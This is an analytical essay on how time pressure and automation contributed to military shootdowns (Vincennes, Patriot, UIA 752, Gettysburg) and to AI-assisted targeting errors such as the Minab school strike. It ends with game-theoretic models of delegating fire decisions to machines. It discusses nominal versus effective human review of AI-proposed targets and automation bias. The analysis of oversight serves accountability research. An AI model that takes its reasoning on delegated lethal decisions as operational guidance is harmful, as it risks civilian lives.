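| 5 min | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire, because the ship had detected no fighter radar |
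| 6 min | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Within the next minute, an operator began reporting that it was descending |
| 7 min | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 7 min 43 s | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The Airbus's transponder, which answers radar queries with a code, sent only a civilian code. The F-14 report came from a separate console that briefly displayed a military code. The operator had pointed this console at the runway as the Airbus took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds, and it did not follow the plane automatically. Fogarty's team thought the console had probably picked up a military aircraft parked at the airport. The crew had reason to expect an F-14 because Iran had moved at least one to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier and because there had been intelligence warnings of an attack over the American holiday weekend.

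The false altitude is harder to explain. The Airbus climbed throughout, but from about 15 miles out a petty officer reported, more and more loudly, that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer was so sure he was tracking an F-14 that he unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty's team also considered a simpler possibility, that he read out the falling range as if it were the altitude.

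*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, gives a third explanation. Aegis first gave the Airbus the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for it. 4474 was reassigned to an American jet about to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

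Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up of track numbers between ships, but their timeline gives some support to Cox's account. It shows an operator on the Vincennes selecting track 4474 for five seconds, a minute or two before Rogers fired, when that track was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the target's speed as 445 and 450 knots, while the Airbus was flying at about 380.

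Rogers made his decision seven minutes and five seconds after the first detection, and about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was busy with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

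Rogers had said he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited, which gave him about 80 more seconds. During that time he received false reports that the aircraft was descending. Checking the altitude read-out twice would have taken a few seconds and shown that it was climbing.

If Rogers had waited another minute before turning the key, the Airbus would have been about five miles away and probably levelling off at its assigned 14,000 feet, which would have looked less like an attack. But Rogers thought he was facing a fighter that might carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and his own missiles became less effective within ten miles. He was also thinking of the frigate USS Stark, which had lost 37 sailors the year before after not firing at an approaching Iraqi jet.

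The Sides had the same few minutes and a less capable radar, and its captain, David Carlson, concluded that the aircraft was no threat. Cox says Carlson took it for an airliner because it was climbing steadily and emitted no fighter signals, but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that an Aegis ship had better information. The Department of Defense record gives partly different reasons, including that the aircraft would not pass close to his ship. Two of his sailors remembered identifying it as a pilgrimage flight about three minutes before Rogers fired. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers because the Sides was not in a gunfight, but it shows that a crew could judge the aircraft correctly in the time available.

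Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Fogarty's team concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on what he knew, but that he might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

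### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In two American Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the machine was wrong and the crews believed it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to find out what had gone wrong.

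On 23 March 2003 Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, according to *Machine Failing*, an article on how software development contributes to military accidents. The inquiry also thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so another minute might well have saved it. But a crew who believed the classification would have expected a missile to hit their radar if they waited.

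Commanders then tried to give people time to check a target before firing. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. About ten days after the first accident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared where the missile should have been, it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

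Nobody had decided to shoot at that moment. Another minute would have helped only if somebody had used it to question the track or ask which mode the batteries were in. An Army board thought the tactical director should have stopped the engagement after the launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

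Hawley counts these as two of 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* counts 12 and adds a third case of friendly fire, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery with a missile. The numbers are small, but by either count Patriot was a serious danger to the aircraft it was meant to protect.

Hawley mostly blames how the Army used automation. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army trusted automatic mode more while reducing its crews' experience and training. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and in both shootdowns the crews did what they had learned to do. Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992.

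The general who asked for the study described an operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers the boredom as dangerous as the panic, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and when something odd happens they first have to work out what is going on. An operator who can't tell when the machine is wrong has no basis for overruling it, so Hawley calls an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

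He is not sure any training would be adequate for this job. The Army now teaches Patriot operators to question the system's classifications, but he reports that similar incidents still happened in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation. A few hours later an air-defence crew of its Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 about three minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

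Iran's accident investigators gave a longer chain of causes. The crew had not properly realigned the radar after moving their missile system, so the directions it showed were off by more than 100 degrees. This made an airliner leaving Tehran appear to be flying towards the city. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without the approval the rules required. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

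Another minute would have allowed another call to the command centre, and perhaps time to notice that the supposed cruise missile was large and climbing, but it would not have corrected the radar's alignment. The operator had about half a minute between the two launches and still fired again. Iranian officials also had hours to consider whether to close the airspace, and Canadian government investigators later criticised them for keeping it open. Other airliners had taken off from the same airport that morning. Most of what is known about the operator comes from Iran, which had an interest in presenting the shootdown as one person's error under pressure.

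### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, during Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, USS Gettysburg, an American Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile exploded. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship's crew had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

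This time the crew lacked good data. According to the Navy's investigation, summarised in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the system that identifies friendly aircraft had been malfunctioning for weeks, and the data link between ships and jets had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed both were working. They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, so they had labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than friendly.

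Another minute would very probably have helped. At 11:25 p.m., as the Gettysburg began firing, the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed cruise missile was. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, the officer in charge of the group's engagements gave no order to stop. The Gettysburg did not fire at a third jet it had targeted, but the delay shows that an officer may not reach a decision even with five minutes to do so.

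The Gettysburg's captain had reason to hurry, because an anti-ship cruise missile leaves little time. But the investigators judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose reported, and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up when a decision looks wrong), but not a shortage of time.

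### Whether shortage of time was the cause

With one more minute for each crew and nothing else changed, the F/A-18 shot down by the Gettysburg and the Tornado would probably have survived, but the F/A-18 shot down by the Patriot crew probably would not have. It is hard to say whether the two airliners would have survived, though there is little sign that either crew that fired on them was about to discover its mistake.

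More time helps only if better information reaches the person deciding within that time. If the reports are misleading, waiting only makes a captain more confident in his mistake, and this seems to have happened during Rogers's extra 80 seconds.

Rogers also ran short of attention before he ran out of time. The Vincennes tracked the Airbus for seven minutes, but he was fighting gunboats and could give it less than one. Software that identified the aircraft sooner would still have left him fighting the gunboats. He needed someone free to compare the crew's reports with the Aegis displays, but the officer responsible for this was also reporting to headquarters by radio.

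The Navy was partly responsible for how little time the crew had. Cox writes that Rogers had a reputation for aggressiveness and had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Crowe acknowledged that operating close to an airfield wasted much of the warning that a long-range radar provides. At the Airbus's speed, each ten miles between the ship and the runway gave the crew a little over a minute and a half.

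These cases are also all failures, so they can't show how often crews with equally little time get it right. The crew of the USS Carney, for example, got through months of Houthi attacks in which they had only seconds to decide about ballistic missiles. An airliner is much easier to mistake for a fighter than for a ballistic missile, which suggests that short deadlines do the most harm when the target is ambiguous.

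### Training, displays and rules

Poor training explains the Patriot and Gettysburg cases better than it explains the Vincennes. Fogarty's team judged the cruiser's crew adequately trained, except for the inexperienced officer who coordinated its air defence. The officer repeatedly pressed "engage" without first choosing a weapon, while a colleague asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles. The crew may also have been well trained for the wrong problem. *Machine Failing* cites a report by Congress's auditor, from the month of the shootdown, which found that crews in Aegis tests could roughly predict where, when and how the next threat would appear. Such tests are weak evidence of whether a crew can recognise an airliner during a gunfight.

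*Machine Failing* blames the way the armed forces buy software. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed, and nothing on the consoles showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare two readings taken at different times. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of climb or descent. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came back for a single meeting of a few hours. After seeing a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended that the Navy examine adding such an indicator.

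This explains the altitude error persuasively, because the missing indicator would have addressed that mistake. It explains the whole accident less persuasively, because Rogers's adviser did not look at the number he already had and might not have looked at an arrow either. The article argues that even the best-trained crew could have struggled with Aegis in combat. That may be true, but it doesn't show that training mattered little.

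The article's case is stronger for Patriot. Problems with telling friend from foe had already appeared in exercises, and in 2005 a Defense Science Board task force said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. But the article accepts that the false ballistic missile track would have been hard to discover during development.

The rules of engagement made some of these mistakes easier. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first, and local instructions classed every flight from Iran as a presumed enemy until someone showed otherwise. Changing such a rule takes no time away from a crew's decision, but it makes the opposite mistake, failing to fire at a real attacker, more likely.

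After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the crews from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested. In Tehran, the operator already needed permission to fire, but the message did not get through and the operator fired anyway.

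### Mistakes toward and against the machine

The Patriot crews showed the clearest automation bias, accepting a wrong classification because it came from the system. The Vincennes crew had a correct track but acted on what they told each other. They also relied partly on the machine, since the F-14 identification began as a code on a display. They believed the one display that fitted their expectations, although the main system had shown a civilian code from the start. In Tehran, the operator trusted a misaligned radar and also broke the rule meant to guard against such errors.

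A general instruction to trust the machine more would have helped only Iran Air 655, and an instruction to trust it less would have helped only the Tornado. The crews needed more specific checks. On the Vincennes, somebody had to read the altitude twice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have seen the same wrong label everywhere on their own screens, so they needed a source outside Patriot, such as another radar or a controller who knew where the British aircraft were.

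## Human review when AI proposes targets in large numbers

An officer who approves strikes on buildings is usually under time pressure from the number of proposals waiting, not from an incoming missile. If software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and one person reviews them all, that person has about 86 seconds for each. The US Army aims for 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers would have 72 seconds for each decision, and spending ten minutes on each would require about 167 reviewers.

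The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment is the number of targets arriving per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes:

| Targets | Time to review each | Reviewers at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 1 |
| 1,000 a day | 10 minutes | 7 |
| 1,000 a day | 2 hours | 83 |
| 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds | 20 |
| 1,000 an hour | 10 minutes | 167 |
| 1,000 an hour | 2 hours | 2,000 |

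On the first day of the war on Iran, seven reviewers at a time, or 21 people in three shifts, could have given each of 1,000 targets ten minutes. Rejecting many proposals would have required more reviewers, since rejected targets take time to review too. When reviewers have only 86 seconds per target, that results from the force's choice of how many reviewers to assign as well as how many targets to strike.

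If targets arrive at 1,000 an hour and 20 reviewers spend ten minutes on each, they finish 120 in the first hour and leave 880. Clearing those would take more than seven hours even if no more came in, and a mobile launcher would have moved by then. Shortening reviews to keep up harms doubtful cases most, because approving a target is quick and following up a doubt is slow. At the pace needed to keep up, a reviewer who spends half an hour making calls about one suspicious building uses the time available for 25 targets.

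Proposing more targets also leads to more mistakes. Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong. Without useful review, a staff that strikes 100 targets a day hits two wrong ones, and a staff that strikes 1,000 hits 20. Reviewers at the higher volume would have to catch nine in ten errors to bring the number back down to two.

### What a reviewer has to establish

A reviewer has to know what the target is, what people use it for now, and which civilians are nearby. They must then judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

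To establish what a building is used for now, a reviewer needs recent information much more than time to think. Someone can study a ten-year-old photograph of a barracks for an hour without learning that it is now a clinic, while a photograph from last week might show the change in a minute. Information about whether civilians are present goes out of date even faster, since a school is full in the morning and empty at night. Confirming identity takes more thought for some targets than for others. A good picture may be enough to identify a missile launcher, but deciding whether a man is a fighter can mean weighing his phone calls, his movements and the people he knows.

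Judging proportionality takes thought and depends on the reviewer's other answers being right. Elise Baker, a lawyer at the Atlantic Council, told reporters that a school next to a naval base remains a civilian site (Daily Herald). A reviewer who is sure about the base must still consider what a missile would do to the school. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a British practice in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still alienate an ally or a local community whose help the force needs, and no fixed rule settles whether to go ahead.

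More time with the same file helps reviewers catch only some errors. If half of the 20 wrong proposals result from outdated records, reviewers who see only those records will miss all ten, whether they have 86 seconds or a day.

Much of the checking for a fixed target can happen early. Weeks before a war, staff can establish what a building is and what goes on there, and they can check again shortly before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that American reviewers normally do this second check 24 to 48 hours ahead. The 86 seconds are therefore a real limit only when targets are new or nobody did the earlier work.

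### Lavender and the 20-second approval

Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza, is the best-known example of software said to have proposed targets faster than people could properly review them. It searched data on large numbers of people and proposed suspected members of armed groups as targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. At that pace, one officer could approve strikes on 180 people an hour.

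Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They conclude that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike under their rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote to a study of American cadets, which did not itself investigate the question, and they leave aside the details of the controversy. The footnote is a reason to stop quoting the 20 seconds as settled fact, but it does not show that the reviews were thorough.

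If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision came earlier, when commanders chose the probability threshold for putting people on the list. Suppose a system accurately estimates each person's probability of being a fighter. If everyone on the list is at exactly 90%, one in ten is not a fighter, and at 99% it is one in a hundred. The choice of threshold can matter more than a reviewer's decision on any single name, and commanders can take a week to make it. An officer who then approves names one by one may add very little, even with several minutes for each.

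Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, tells an invented story about an analyst in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. Software scores a man seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, and it treats seven and above as membership. The analyst has three minutes to review the man's social media posts, contacts and movements, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. Three more minutes would not have helped with the translated messages, because the analyst can't read the local dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why time alone is an incomplete measure of review.

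### The school in Minab

The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack and found that at least one American missile struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran. In a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

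The school, Shajarah Tayyebeh, stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once belonged to their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that it later had public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and that officers at Central Command had used that data to create the coordinates. Officers are supposed to check old data against recent imagery, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had.

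One analyst had noticed the change and questioned the site's status as early as 2019, according to public reports cited in a July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). According to a Bloomberg investigation, the analyst recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration.

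More serious allegations followed in July, when CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. CNN's sources were all anonymous, and two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If the sources are right, the commanders knew that some of the records needed checking, though not necessarily that this one failed to show a school.

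According to Erfan, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described three failures to Bloomberg: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day could spend 43 seconds on each, while ten people dividing the same work could spend about seven minutes. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

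It is unclear how this fits with CNN's report of warnings. The two accounts may concern different software, in which case people overrode one system's alerts and were reassured when another gave none. Psychologists call the second mistake an error of omission, a form of automation bias in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This function performs the check that staff had reportedly assumed was already happening, though adding it doesn't amount to an admission of fault.

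Anthropic's Claude model worked with Maven during the campaign. A source close to the company told Channel 4 News that Claude had not drawn up lists of targets (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*). According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

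The US military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment had found it at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). The findings reached Central Command in April. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported a different reason in October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff that the report would stay closed until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

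### What part speed played

Some headlines overstate the evidence, such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything, and the leaked findings list reliance on AI as one failure among several.

AI probably did not cause the original error. The wrong label was years old, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the cause was probably a common human mistake. The newspaper compared the strike to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people years before Maven existed. In that case, the CIA supplied bad targeting data based partly on outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

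Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software that compares satellite images could have detected the new walls and entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. By his own account, however, reviewers used such software only after they had noticed something odd, and someone working from the old file had little reason to use it. His argument supports running the comparison on every target, but it doesn't show that the AI in use at the time made the strike any less likely.

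Speed is a more plausible explanation for why nobody caught the error. Preparing more than 1,000 strikes for one day left less time for each target, and CNN's sources linked the bypassed warnings directly to that rush. The rush came from the decision to hit so much on the first day, not from the target itself. A howitzer may move while an officer deliberates, but the building in Minab had been on the same block for years and would have been there the next week. A commander might defend the decision by arguing that surprise is valuable because Iranian forces could disperse once the bombing began. That is a fair argument for striking launchers and ships early, but a much weaker one for striking a building on a base, especially when the building's record carried a warning.

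The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so. What is feasible depends partly on the time available. A ship's crew with nine seconds can't be expected to look for recent satellite images, but a staff with a target list compiled over years can. But a former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that once specialists have listed a building as a possible target, it might not be reviewed again until someone considers a strike. For hundreds of targets, that happens all at once on the eve of a war, when the staff is busiest.

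A slower campaign would probably not have spared the school if staff had only spent ten more minutes on the old file. Looking at a recent photograph for one minute might well have been enough, but they needed a reason to look at it. The unpublished investigation may show whether they skipped this check because of Maven's speed or would have skipped it anyway.

### Nominal and effective approval

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern was that a person can approve every strike and still have no real influence over the choice of targets, which is a different problem from weapons that fire by themselves.

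Commanders say that AI is meant to speed up the kill chain, not control it (Task & Purpose, 2026). In written testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) said that Maven's developers build tools that "amplify human judgment", and that coordinating targeting in Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks. The best version of this argument is that software gathers the information, so people have more time to check.

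The arithmetic allows for it. Take Cukor's estimate that staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, and suppose one target took 100 minutes. If software makes the gathering ten times faster, it takes about 10 minutes instead of 97. The staff now have a choice about the next 100 minutes:

| Targets handled | Analysis of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 minutes |
| 4 | 15 minutes |
| 8 | a little under 3 minutes |

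With four targets instead of one, they would strike more and still examine each for five times as long as before. The commanders' reply therefore correctly describes what the software makes possible, but the longer review happens only if somebody decides not to use all the saved time on further targets. Feldstein, the former US official, told O'Connor that armed forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and the reports about Minab suggest the same priority.

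Human approval is effective if the reviewer would probably reject a wrong target, and nominal if it is required but the reviewer would give it whether the target was right or wrong. Effective approval requires time, information that could contradict the proposal, and the freedom to say no. An officer who knows that commanders have already bypassed warnings to fill a list will need some courage to remove a target from it.

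Outsiders can't easily tell careful review from automatic approval. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all proposals, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Outsiders therefore learn little from a high approval rate, and even less from a statement that humans are always in the loop. They need to know what share of the wrong proposals reviewers rejected, which can be measured only by investigating the results afterwards or planting known errors in the queue.

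Better software doesn't automatically make review more effective, either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Total mistakes may still fall because the machine makes fewer. But a staff that sees hundreds of good proposals in a row will be poorly prepared for a bad one, as the Patriot crews were.

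In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) concludes that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself and that the whole process of choosing targets needs redesign. She notes that misidentification was already common before the current AI tools. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that it caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. From 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but the Trump administration later eliminated most of those positions. Crootof blames the institution rather than the software. This seems broadly right for Minab, although an institution that buys software to strike faster is also deciding how much checking it can do.

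Summers expects existing oversight to fail at machine speed and wants governments to redesign it. One proposal in Congress would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This check could catch a misread image or a bad translation. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated database entry was the kind of source a reviewer would have consulted.

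## What happens when both sides decide faster

Suppose two navies watch each other across a narrow strait, and each takes ten minutes to check a warning before it fires. One buys software that lets it respond in one minute, so it can now fire while the other is still checking. Then the other navy buys similar software. Now neither is faster, and each has nine fewer minutes to discover that a warning is false.

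When both sides decide faster, their speed advantages cancel out, but a person still needs just as long to check a radar track. If two navies have each cut their decision time from ten minutes, both would be better off returning to that pace together, but each may be afraid to slow down alone.

### The delegation game

Each side can choose a reviewed response, in which a person checks the warning before anyone fires, or a delegated response, in which the machine fires by itself. A simple version of the game needs three quantities:

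- g is what a side gains by being faster than its opponent.
- l is what it loses by being slower.
- e is the harm to expect from one side's machine firing by mistake. Such a mistake could start a war, so it harms both sides equally.

If both sides review, each gets 0. A side that delegates alone gets g − e. Its opponent gets −l − e, because it is slower and also suffers from the machine's mistakes. If both delegate, neither side is faster, but each suffers from both machines' mistakes, so each gets −2e.

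Against an opponent who reviews, delegating pays if g is greater than e. Against one who delegates, it pays if l is greater than e. With e = 2 and l = 3, the result depends on g:

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma (g = 3) | Stag hunt (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both review | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one delegates | 1 for the delegator, −5 for the other | −1 for the delegator, −5 for the other |
| Both delegate | −4 each | −4 each |

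When g is 3, delegation is dominant, meaning that each side does better by delegating no matter what the other does. So both delegate and get −4, when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

When g is 1, a side that delegates alone makes itself worse off, so mutual review is stable. Mutual delegation is also stable, because a side that went back to reviewing would get −5 instead of −4. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Each side's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to review. Reviewing is better if the chance that the opponent also reviews is above (l − e)/(l − g), which is one half in this example. If l, the loss from being slower, is 6 instead of 3, the chance has to be above 80%.

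If e is greater than both g and l, each side should review whatever the other does. If better machines cut e from 2 to 0.5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each side now gains by delegating alone. Both sides then delegate and get −1 each, which is much better than −4 but worse than if both reviewed, as they could before if they trusted each other.

A government that mainly wants to avoid being attacked has a small g and a large l, so it may well be in a stag hunt. One that hopes to win by striking quickly is more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma. The same weapons can therefore produce either game, and outsiders can't easily tell which one a government thinks it is playing.

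In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) present autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while a rival makes the same choice. They also had an AI model match real risks to simple games. It found about three plausible games for each risk that involved strategic interaction, so treating autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma is partly the modeller's choice.

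They then gave 15 AI models 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts on various subjects. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both players together 47% of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas and only 57% in the stag hunts, where mutual restraint is stable. The models differed as widely as they had in Payne's simulated crises. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

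### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Governments choose how much to delegate well before a crisis. Once a crisis begins, they also have to decide whether to attack before the other side does. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

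Schelling gives peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack a value of h, being the victim of one −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. If h is less than 1, neither side wants war. However, there is a chance P that the opponent will attack anyway, through irrationality or by accident. The expected values are

waiting: (1 − P) − Ph

attacking: (1 − P)h

so waiting is better as long as P is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, a side should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 50% likely.

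Surprise doesn't always succeed. If it does so with probability Q, the limit becomes

P < 1 − Qh

A victim with less time to respond is easier to surprise, so shorter response times raise Q and lower the limit. Suppose h is 0.95. If each side has an hour to get its aircraft off the ground, and surprise works 40% of the time, a side should wait unless the chance of being attacked exceeds 62%. If each has five minutes and surprise always works, the limit falls to 5%, so a small suspicion is enough to justify striking first.

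Schelling calculated that if both players are rational and know each other's P, worrying about the other's worries does not make either more likely to attack. Both attack at once if P is above the limit for either of them, and otherwise they wait. This result is more limited than the idea that fear feeds on itself, for which people often cite him.

He did find a spiral if the players are nervous, because each one's fright makes the other more likely to shoot. He also found one for rational players who rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. A side that feels threatened will demand less evidence before it responds, so it misses fewer real attacks but responds to more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its opponent, who then has reason to demand less evidence too. Each adjustment is sensible, but together they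 make both sides less safe, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides are alike and peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack, both would even prefer having no warning systems to the ones they end up with.

A fast response can also reduce tension, since an attacker has less hope of surprising a defender who can respond before the weapons land. Delegation therefore lowers Q, which makes deliberate attack less attractive, but may raise P through mistakes. Those mistakes matter less if a force can survive an attack that comes without warning, because its commanders can wait before responding.

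In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling warned against technology that "puts a premium on haste in a crisis". He wrote that knowing a force does not depend on instant reaction "may permit the enemy, too, to wait a few minutes".

### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose that each navy's sensors produce one false alarm every 100 days, and that reviewers recognise 99% of these alarms as false when they have ten minutes to check, but 80% when they have one minute.

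| | Ten minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that reviewers miss | 1% | 20% |
| Mistaken responses by one navy | One in 10,000 days (27 years) | One in 500 days (16 months) |
| Chance that one navy makes a mistake in a 30-day crisis | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Chance that either does | 0.6% | 11% |

Reviewers who catch 80% of false alarms let through 20 times as many as reviewers who catch 99%. This difference raises Schelling's P for a month-long crisis from 0.3% to 5.8%. That is just above the 5% limit in the example where surprise always works, so each navy has a reason to attack even if both would much rather have peace.

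Better technology could let the navies keep the one-minute review without making more mistakes than before. This would be possible if their sensors gave a false alarm only once in 2,000 days. Software might also gather the evidence so quickly that a person could judge it as well in a minute as before. These numbers are invented, however, and they depend on false alarms being no more common in a crisis. Both navies would then be flying more aircraft and moving ships in unusual ways, so there would be more activity for the sensors to misread.

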